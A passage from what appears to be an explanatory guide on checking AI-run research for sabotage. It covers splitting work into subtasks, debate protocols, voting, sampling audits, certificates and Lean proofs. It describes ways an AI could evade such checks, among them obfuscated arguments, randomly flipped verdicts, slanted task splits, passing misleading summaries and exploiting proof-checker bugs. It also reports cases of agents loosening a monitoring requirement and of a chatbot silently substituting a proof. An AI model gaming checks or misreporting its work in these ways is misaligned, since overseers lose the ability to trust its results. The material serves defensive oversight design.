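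Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies process supervision to literature reviews. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them could search for papers and ask whether each one addresses the right question, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. Another person can check any of these answers without having a view on whether iron supplements help.

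Ought also warns that developers will be tempted to undo this structure, because training all the parts together can almost always raise a measured score. But the parts then lose their separate meanings. If a company rewarded all eight workers in the truthful-reporting study whenever the method appeared to succeed, it would train the judge of the summaries to favour that result.

Dividing the work into subtasks is also not enough if one worker does them all in sequence. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* describes one method in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single pass, and another, factored decomposition, in which it answers each subquestion in a new context. Only the second method restricts what the model can see while it answers.

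### What splitting prevents

Splitting the work makes errors easier to locate. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models a process in which each stage blurs the difference between good and bad work at earlier stages. If each stage preserves at most 85 percent of the signal about an earlier step, at most about 20 percent is left after ten stages. The number of finished products an inspector needs to find the faulty stage therefore grows exponentially with that stage's distance from the end. In one example, a chip factory with this rate of loss and 10,000 test wafers can trace a fault back about 47 stages, so a 50-stage process needs at least one inspection along the way.

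The company in the truthful-reporting study is much worse off than the factory. It has only one finished study and doesn't know what the right result would have been, so it can learn almost nothing about the individual steps from the conclusion.

Emadi also finds that evenly spaced checks are best if every stage degrades the signal equally, and that otherwise the checks should be closer together where the signal degrades fastest. This analysis covers errors in general and doesn't account for an opponent who chooses where to make them. To catch sabotage, the company should also check immediately after the steps that can change the result most.

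Splitting the work also makes it harder to steer the result. The agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment became suspicious of estimates that contradicted their assigned beliefs. A worker that judges 20 unlabelled summaries has no such estimate to react to. It can be strict or lenient, but this affects both copies. If strict judging raises the share of summaries judged misleading from 30 to 40 percent for the untrained copy and from 20 to 30 percent for the trained one, the measured benefit of training is still 10 percentage points.

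Such a worker can still hide a benefit by reversing some of its verdicts at random. Reversing 10 percent of them shrinks a true difference of 10 points to 8, and reversing half removes the difference entirely. The acceptance test includes planted summaries to catch this.

### How a split can go wrong

The choice of subtasks can bias all the work that follows. As Ought points out, decomposing a task is itself a subtask that an AI can do. An AI that wanted the training method to look good could leave out subtask 5. The judge would then have no independent list of failures and might accept a summary because it reads well, even though every remaining worker did exactly what the company asked. People should therefore design or approve the split, after asking several models what it leaves out.

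Some work is hard to split up at all. Ought gives the example of a problem from the middle of a math textbook. Solving it takes concepts that a reader learns over many earlier chapters, and a series of people with 15 minutes each would have to pass on all that understanding in writing. Noticing an unexpected pattern across thousands of summaries may be similarly hard to split. The company could let one AI explore the 500 tasks set aside for exploration, and split up only the confirmatory study, on which it will base its decision.

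The conclusion can also be unsound even if every part is sound. Suppose the pool in subtask 1 contains mostly short tasks, every later verdict is correct, and the study concludes that the method makes the model more truthful about coding. Each part would pass its test, but the study would provide little evidence about long tasks, where models leave more work unfinished. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports the same problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading overall, which left the honest debater with no single false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by letting the debaters argue about whether the claims together supported the answer. A company can likewise create a separate subtask in which a reviewer checks whether the parts support the conclusion.

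Requirements may weaken as workers pass them on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* covers an October 2026 incident report in which an OpenAI agent loosened a safety requirement while delegating work. Both agents then took the looser wording as permission to ignore the requirement. Each worker should receive its requirements word for word from the locked plan, not from the previous worker, and the acceptance test should use the original wording.

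### Obfuscated arguments

An AI may also be able to split a false claim so that nobody, including the AI itself, can find the false part. Barnes and Christiano discovered this when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose subclaims that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. With enough of these subclaims, the argument almost certainly contained false claims, but neither debater knew which ones. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long, correct argument.

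They illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, and split this into two subclaims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above it. At least one of these is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and there is no publicly known way to do that quickly on an ordinary computer. Splitting each range again only moves the problem to smaller ranges. A reviewer who checked a few of them at random would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

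Long arguments also require the judge to be unrealistically confident in each step. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single point. Emadi calculates that if each step is 99 percent likely to be correct, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of being entirely correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

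#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw:

1. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. Another AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
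4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a question that a person can judge.

The prover gains points if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they are wrong in the other direction. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The subclaim that the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if the prover hides a flaw this way again at the next level, the error there is at most 1 percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither AI can find.

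Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover using comparable computing effort. The proof requires a small number of subclaims at each level, because the bound on the estimator's effort grows exponentially with that number.

The drawback is that an honest prover can also lose if its argument is fragile, so it needs a stable argument to win reliably. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument has stability s if its conclusion then has a probability of at most s × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

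For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so s = 4. If each favourable study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4 percent. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true has s = 100. With the same 1 percent chance of error in each subclaim, the chance that the conclusion is wrong could be as high as 100 percent, because the errors might be arranged so that exactly one always occurs.

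The protocol cannot distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false claim, so it rejects both. It therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case relies on this kind of debate, acknowledge that the debate would not be very useful if many of the relevant questions lacked stable arguments. It is still unknown how often research questions have them. The results are purely theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper.

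A company can use the idea of stability without running debates. It could divide the coding tasks into five sets, give each set to separate workers, and adopt the training method only if at least four sets show the required gain. If the method does nothing and no set would show that gain when tested honestly, a saboteur would have to corrupt the results of four sets to get it adopted.

### A million steps without an error

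*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates decomposition on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks.

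Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every vote on every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position after it. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. It solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

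The voting is effective because independent errors seldom coincide. If each vote is right with probability p, and the right move competes with a single wrong one, the right move reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a model that errs once in a thousand moves, close to the rate in the experiment, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
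|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

This is affordable only if the steps are small. When each worker makes many moves, two workers rarely produce exactly the same sequence, and the expected cost of running them rises exponentially with the number of moves per worker.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such systems could also be safer, since each worker has a narrow view, auditors can check its output easily, and separate workers have less opportunity to collude. This is plausible for work like subtask 5, where the record is enough to establish what happened. But the researchers gave the model the strategy in advance, and every position had one correct next move. They describe the result as a test of execution and leave insight, such as finding the strategy, to future work, though much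 of research requires insight.

Even in this simple puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. A few positions were much harder for the model than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a move were also both wrong more often than they would be by chance when the system accepted very long answers, especially if it repaired badly formatted ones too. Discarding both kinds of answer removed some of these shared errors.

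When a model usually gets a step wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, requiring one answer to lead by three votes cuts the chance of a right answer to 23 percent. Similarly, if the judge in the truthful-reporting study tended to excuse summaries that leave out unfinished work, more votes would make the wrong verdict more certain. Copies that share a hidden aim might also vote alike. A unanimous vote among copies is therefore good evidence against random slips but very weak evidence against a shared bias or sabotage.

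### Errors that different models share

The company can give the same subtask to models from different developers and compare their answers. This helps less than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

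Newer evidence supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading AI judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that on about 3 percent of questions, every model was wrong. That was far more than the correlations between pairs of models predicted, although the estimate is based on few such questions.

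*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models making rough numerical estimates tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. Several models may therefore make errors that all favour one conclusion without any of them having a hidden aim.

Adding more models cannot remove a shared error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a floor for the error rate of a majority vote among equally accurate models:

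lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r).

Here e is the error rate of one model, r measures how strongly a common factor drives the models' errors, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time and r is 0.5, the vote is wrong at least 3.5 percent of the time, no matter how many models vote.

A majority vote can also do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so some model had the right answer to about nine tenths of the questions the majority got wrong.

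This is a reason for a company worried about sabotage to have a person look at each case where two workers disagree on the same subtask, instead of accepting the majority answer. Using 15 models would produce far too many disagreements to examine, so the company might use two or three that are as different as possible, such as a leading model and an open-weight one. An ordinary program or a person is better still where either can do the subtask, since their errors are less likely to match those of a language model.

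### Checking a sample

People usually cannot redo every subtask, so they have to check a sample. Suppose that 10 of the 200 judging jobs are flawed and the company checks 20 at random. If the checks are perfect, the company has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one flawed job. On average, however, it finds only one of the ten, because it checks only a tenth of the jobs.

Checks are seldom perfect. If they miss half of the flaws in the parts they cover, each flaw has a 5 percent chance of being found. The chance of finding at least one of ten flaws is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent.

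If its checks never missed a flaw, the company would have to examine 51 jobs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw, and 187 for a 50 percent chance of finding all ten. Finding no flaws in a sample of 20 jobs is weak reassurance, because even if 26 of the 200 jobs were flawed, about 5 percent of samples of that size would contain none of them.

Sampling works best against sabotage that requires many flaws. If a saboteur has to corrupt 40 of 200 jobs to change the conclusion, checking a random 20 will catch at least one of them 99 percent of the time, assuming the check never misses a flaw. If corrupting two jobs is enough, the chance falls to 19 percent. The company should therefore check every subtask that could change the result on its own, such as the selection of tasks, the analysis code and the written conclusion, and use sampling only for large numbers of similar jobs.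 It should also draw the sample after the workers have submitted their outputs, so that they can't find out which jobs will be checked and do only those well.

### Repair the flaw and look for others

One flaw in a sample of 20 suggests that there are about ten in the full 200. If the company corrects only the one it found, most of the damage remains. The alternative is to treat any flaw as a reason to check all the jobs. In the example with ten flawed jobs, the two policies compare as follows:

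| Policy | Average flaws left with perfect checks | Average flaws left if checks miss half |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only the flaws found in the sample | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Check all 200 jobs if the sample reveals a flaw | 3.4 | 7.8 |

With perfect checks, the second policy requires about 139 checks on average instead of 20. If the checks miss half of the flaws, even examining every job from the start would leave five undetected. The money may then be better spent on improving the acceptance test than on enlarging the sample.

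The company should follow the same procedure whether the flaw looks like confusion, a shared bias or sabotage. A wrong verdict distorts the result equally in each case, and the company can rarely tell the cause from a single flaw. If it widened its search only after proving bad intent, it would hardly ever widen it, because each act of diffuse sabotage can pass for an honest mistake.

When a job's output is faulty, the company should give the job to a different kind of worker and rerun every later step that used that output. It should also check other jobs, starting with those that used the same model and instructions, and record which way each flaw would have moved the result. If most of the flaws favour the training method, the company should discard all of that model's verdicts and have people or another model judge the summaries again, even if it never learns why.

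The company can stop checking when any remaining flaws couldn't change its decision. Suppose a flawed job typically contains four wrong verdicts. With 2,000 summaries from each copy, ten such jobs could add at most 2 percentage points to the measured benefit. If the company requires a gain of 5 points, a measured gain of 8 is enough, because the true gain would still be at least 6. A measured gain of 6 would require more checking, because the true gain could be as low as 4.

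## Require intermediate results that can be verified

A check can catch more when the worker submits evidence with its answer. If a judge returns only "7 of these 20 summaries are misleading", the company has to trust the count or repeat the work. If the judge also returns the misleading sentence from each of the seven summaries and the log line that contradicts it, a person can confirm each verdict in about a minute.

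The table lists six kinds of artifact, starting with the kind that requires the most trust in the AI:

| Artifact | What it establishes | Cost of checking | Specification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | What the AI reports having done | Minutes of reading, which cannot confirm it | Whether any of it happened |
| Complete log | What the AI ran, including failed attempts | Hours of reading, or an AI auditor | Whether the steps were good choices |
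| Rerunnable code with fixed data and random seeds | This code and data produce the reported numbers | The computing cost of another run | Whether the data are sound and the code measures the right thing |
| Tests written by someone else | The work is correct in the tested cases | Writing the tests; running them is cheap | Every case that nobody thought to test |
| Answer with a certificate | The answer is right for this input | Usually far less than finding the answer | Whether the input describes the real problem |
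| Machine-checked proof | The theorem follows from its definitions and axioms | Computing time for the proof, expert time for the statement | Whether the theorem is the claim that people care about |

A log is more trustworthy than a summary only if the company's own systems write the log. Rerunning code catches invented numbers but not bias, because a slanted exclusion rule gives the same slanted result every time. Tests often miss rare faults. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests.

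### Answers that come with a certificate

A certifying algorithm returns an answer with a certificate, which is evidence a simple checker can use to confirm the answer. The check does not depend on how the algorithm found the answer.

Suppose the company wants to divide some coding tasks between two workers so that neither gets two tasks that share code. It can draw each task as a point and join two points with a line if their tasks share code. The division is possible exactly when this graph is bipartite, meaning the company can colour each point red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one.

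- **A two-colouring proves that a graph is bipartite.** Tasks A, B, C and D have the lines A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The AI colours A and C red and B and D blue. The checker looks at the four lines and confirms that each one joins different colours.
- **An odd cycle proves that a graph is not bipartite.** If A and C also share code, the AI returns the cycle A–B–C–A. If A is red, B must be blue and C must be red, so the line from C back to A joins two red points. This happens in any cycle with an odd number of lines. The checker only has to confirm that the three lines exist.

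A wrong answer in either direction would fail the check. However, if the AI also made the graph, it could leave out the line A–C. Its colouring would then be correct for the graph but wrong for the tasks, so the company should prepare the input itself.

For many questions, an AI can give easily checked proof of only one of the possible answers. For example, it can prove that a program has a bug by supplying an input that crashes the program, but it has no comparable way to prove that it searched thoroughly and found none. An AI can therefore hide a problem or save effort by reporting that it found nothing.

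Two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 show how much verification time a certificate can save in cryptography. Both were developed with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes this attack as very easy to verify, because anyone can run it on a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from a US standards competition (The Hacker News, 2026). The second result sped up an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and running code does not confirm such a speedup so easily. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Claude developed it in about a week, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming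 confident that it was correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker applies the same idea to mathematics. *Lean* (Freer, 2026) compares the certificates used in cryptography with the proofs that people and AI systems write in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In both cases, a small, trusted program checks the result of a search, so nobody has to trust the search itself. In Lean, this program is called the kernel.

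Take the theorem that the square of an even number is even:

1. People define "even". A whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. They state the theorem: for every n, if n is even, then n² is even.
3. The AI supplies a proof, which works like a recipe. Given k with n = 2k, let j = 2k². Then n² = 4k² = 2j, so n² is even.
4. Lean expands the recipe into elementary steps, and the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules. It rejects the proof if any step does not follow.
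5. On request, Lean lists the axioms, the assumptions without proof, on which the theorem relies.

A proof that passes a proof checker is guaranteed to establish its statement, and *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that nobody has to read the proof itself. This is useful because AI systems now write proofs that are too long to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long.

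### What people have to fix

The guarantee covers only the theorem exactly as someone wrote it, so people have to control everything that gives it meaning.

A theorem can be misstated in Lean. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

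A short theorem can depend on many lines of definitions. Xena Project describes a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of them. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were right. The proof is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes, since a wrong definition usually makes a theorem impossible to prove, but it is much weaker evidence against sabotage, since a saboteur could choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

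*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a theorem can compile even if nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, any claim about all summaries that are both longer and shorter than 100 words is true, because no such summary exists.

An AI writing a Lean proof could assume the result as an axiom, or leave a gap with Lean's placeholder for missing proofs. The usual safeguard is to list every axiom behind a theorem and accept only Lean's three standard ones, as *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) does. A change in the list is not always suspicious. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that one of the standard axioms appeared in the lists for eight unchanged theorems after a Lean update.

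A company should check an AI's proofs with several up-to-date checkers, because any one checker may have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that could have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), comparator, the tool they recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, stopped the first but not the second. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the second bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that one proof could exploit that bug and a separate one in nanoda at the same time. The company should run the checkers on an isolated machine, because an AI's proof files are also programs.

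Reading statements takes far less time than reading proofs. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. AI can help with this reading but is not yet reliable enough to do it alone. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether Lean code matched the mathematics it was meant to express, using 197 cases from real projects. The best model was right 82.7 percent of the time. Another AI, GPT-6 Astra, supplied most of the reference answers, and people reviewed only the uncertain ones, so the true accuracy may differ somewhat.

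*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) gives the AI a narrower job. Its tool, LeanTrail, uses a model to match each claim in a paper with Lean code, while an ordinary program checks whether the proof is complete. LeanTrail correctly classified about 92 percent of 98 items. Both tests used ordinary projects, but a saboteur could write statements that are harder to judge.

A valid Lean proof also does not show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the chatbot replaced it with a correct one without saying so.

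They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is safe to use, but anyone who reuses a step from the paper has to check it separately.

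### Anthropic's lattice cryptography results

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on geometric problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models found the results, and Anthropic published Lean versions of the main claims. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards for establishing shared keys and for digital signatures, respectively. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential.

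"Eventually" is important here. As an illustration with invented formulas, suppose that for a problem of size n an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³):

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps |

A theorem that the new attack is faster for large enough n would be true, and Lean could check it. But if real systems used n = 1,024, the new attack would be useless against them.

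People had to work out what the real result meant for the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks do. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would take a quantum computer made of more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because older systems are far easier for a quantum computer to break. Someone who saw only the theorem could easily have concluded that organisations should stop moving to the new standards.

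People also have to compare the formal theorems with the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that a theorem can be formally correct without being equivalent to every published claim, and links to a file on such differences in Anthropic's own repository.

Some of the reassuring claims have no proof. Anthropic said it had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on "unstructured" lattices, which lack the extra algebraic structure of those in the standards. A model that searched carelessly or held back would have given the same report. The theorems that support unstructured lattices are better evidence because they do not depend on how hard the model tried. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, has urged AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attempts, according to Coin Insider. Those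 records would at least let others judge the search.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

People had to judge the theorem itself in the case of OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists have long used the theory to describe fundamental forces without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. An OpenAI model produced a written proof on September 9, 2026, and the company finished a Lean version on October 16, according to the press release quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version is about a million lines long and the written proof is 1,147 pages. The five outside physicists who reviewed the work do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

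*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how this committee checked the result. Lean had already verified the formal proof, so the hard question was whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The committee compared the theorem's definitions and problem statement with the standard ones. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, a fault that Lean cannot detect.

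Peter Woit of Columbia University still disputes how OpenAI described the result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem, which is one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. The description excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish further properties. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has at least one limit, but not that the limit is unique. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. The committee, which includes Jaffe, accepted the proof. The theorem is correct either way, and the dispute is about what "existence" has to mean.

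| Case | What Lean checked | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice cryptography | The formal versions of the main claims follow from their definitions | Whether they match the papers; how the attack performs at real sizes; whether to keep the standards |
| Yang–Mills theory | A theory with the stated formal properties exists | Whether those properties describe Yang–Mills theory; whether this kind of existence is enough; who deserves credit |

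The committee's experience suggests that companies should not let whoever makes a claim be the only one to write the theorem that tests it.

### Software with proofs

Proofs can also cover the programs an AI writes. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean, taking a mathematical description of its intended behaviour from existing libraries, and having AI systems prove that the two agree. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar use of Lean for the company's own cryptographic library. Such a proof covers every input that meets the stated conditions, while tests cover only the inputs tried. The proof does not cover errors in the translation, behaviour missing from the description, or faults in the machine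 that runs the program.

The descriptions can be long. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that a full cryptographic protocol may require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean, though Succinct's staff found this much easier than checking every argument in a paper by hand.

In the truthful-reporting study, the company could ask for proofs that the analysis code has two short properties. First, every run either counts exactly once or appears on the list of exclusions. Second, swapping the two copies' data reverses the sign of the measured benefit and changes nothing else. The second property rules out code that treats "copy A" more leniently than "copy B", but not code that is lenient towards a particular writing style, which might favour one copy just as much.

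### Verifying an experiment

No proof can show that the trained copy writes fewer misleading summaries, because that depends on how two real models behave. The company can still verify that the experiment happened as the AI described it.

The company can rerun a sample of the AI's work. Steps without randomness, such as counting verdicts, should give exactly the same output. A model may write a different summary each time, so for summaries the company has to compare the rates at which they are misleading. Suppose the AI reports that 22 percent of the trained copy's summaries are misleading, and the company reruns 200 tasks. The standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the rerun would probably expose a figure that was wrong by 10 points, but not one that was wrong by 3. Keeping the original summaries allows a more sensitive check, because a second judge can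 grade the same summaries and the company can compare the verdicts one by one.

If repeating a whole training run would cost too much, the company may be able to replay only parts of it. During the original run, it saves the order of the data and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the rest of the training state. An engineer then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the result with the saved copy. If a run of 10,000 steps has a checkpoint every 100, replaying five randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints takes about 5 percent of the original compute. Such a small sample would probably catch widespread tampering but could easily miss a single altered stretch.

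Replays often differ slightly from the original run, because chips that do many additions at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The company therefore has to accept small differences. It can find out how large these differences normally are by replaying some stretches that it ran itself.

**Hash the data and models.** Besides comparing the training data with the locked plan, the company should check that the final checkpoint has the same hash as the model that wrote the summaries. Otherwise the AI could train one model honestly and test another. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was first hashed, so the company's systems should save and hash each output before the AI researcher can edit it.

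**Trace every number.** A provenance record connects each reported number to the code and raw outputs behind it. The company can have a script rebuild every number in the report and reject any that it cannot rebuild. The headline figure might have this record:

| | Untrained copy | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Crashed runs dropped | 30 | 60 |
| Summaries judged | 1,970 | 1,940 |
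| Judged misleading | 591 (30.0%) | 427 (22.0%) |

The measured benefit is 8 percentage points, but the record shows that the trained copy had 60 dropped runs and the untrained copy had 30. The company can use these counts to calculate the worst case, in which all 60 would have produced misleading summaries and none of the 30 would have. The rates of misleading summaries would then be 24.4 percent for the trained copy and 29.6 percent for the untrained copy. The benefit would be 5.2 points, still just above the 5 that the company requires.

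### Artifacts for the truthful-reporting study

The company can require the following at each stage:

| Stage | Artifact due | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Select coding tasks | The task pool, the selection code and their hashes | A company script repeats the selection |
| Train the copies | Checkpoints, settings and the order of the data | An engineer outside the project replays some stretches |
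| Run both copies | Raw outputs saved by the company's systems | A script compares them with the log of model use |
| Classify crashed runs | The error message behind each exclusion | A person reads all of them |
| List what happened | A pointer from each listed failure to a line in the record | A script confirms the lines; a different model looks for missing failures |
| Judge the summaries | For each "misleading" verdict, the false sentence or omitted failure and the line that proves it | A person checks a sample; a different model judges the "truthful" ones again |
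| Calculate the result | The code, its two proofs and the provenance record | Lean checks the proofs; a person reads the theorems; a script rebuilds the numbers |
| Write the conclusion | A link from each claim to the numbers that support it | A person who did none of the earlier work |

The judge can prove that a summary is misleading by pointing to the evidence, but it can't prove that a summary is truthful this way because there is nothing to point to. A judge trying to make the method look good would therefore do best to pass misleading summaries from the trained copy, if it could tell which summaries came from that copy. The company should spend most of its checking effort on the "truthful" verdicts.

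### When true artifacts support a false conclusion

Someone might object that the conclusion could be wrong even if every artifact is genuine. Suppose the training method teaches the model to run fewer tests. Under the locked plan, a summary is misleading if it makes a false statement or omits a failed test, and a model that runs fewer tests has fewer failures to omit. The logs, verdicts and numbers would all be correct, and the measured benefit would be real under the company's definition. But the model would be no more honest, and its code would probably be worse.

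The objection is right, and stricter checking of the same artifacts would not help. The company has to test whether its measure captures the claim, as the Yang–Mills committee did when it wrote stronger tests. Before the study, people can ask how a worthless method might produce the required gain and, for each way they think of, add an artifact that would reveal it. Here, the company could run a fixed set of tests after every task, regardless of which tests the model chose to run, and count any failure that the summary leaves out. Both copies would then face the same tests, so skipping tests would no longer improve the score.

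People will not think of every such loophole, so the written conclusion should claim no more than the artifacts support. The company can check a claim like "On these 2,000 tasks, the method reduced how often the model made false statements or left out test failures." The reviewer should send back a conclusion that says "The method makes the model honest," because that goes well beyond the evidence.

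## Test what the AI could still do within the rules

The company now has a locked plan, eight separate subtasks and a list of artifacts to collect, but it designed these around the kinds of harm it could think of. Before relying on the workflow, the company should try to break it. It should also try the same attacks on an unrestricted version of the study, because comparing the results shows how much the restrictions achieve.

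### Give the AI workers opposed beliefs

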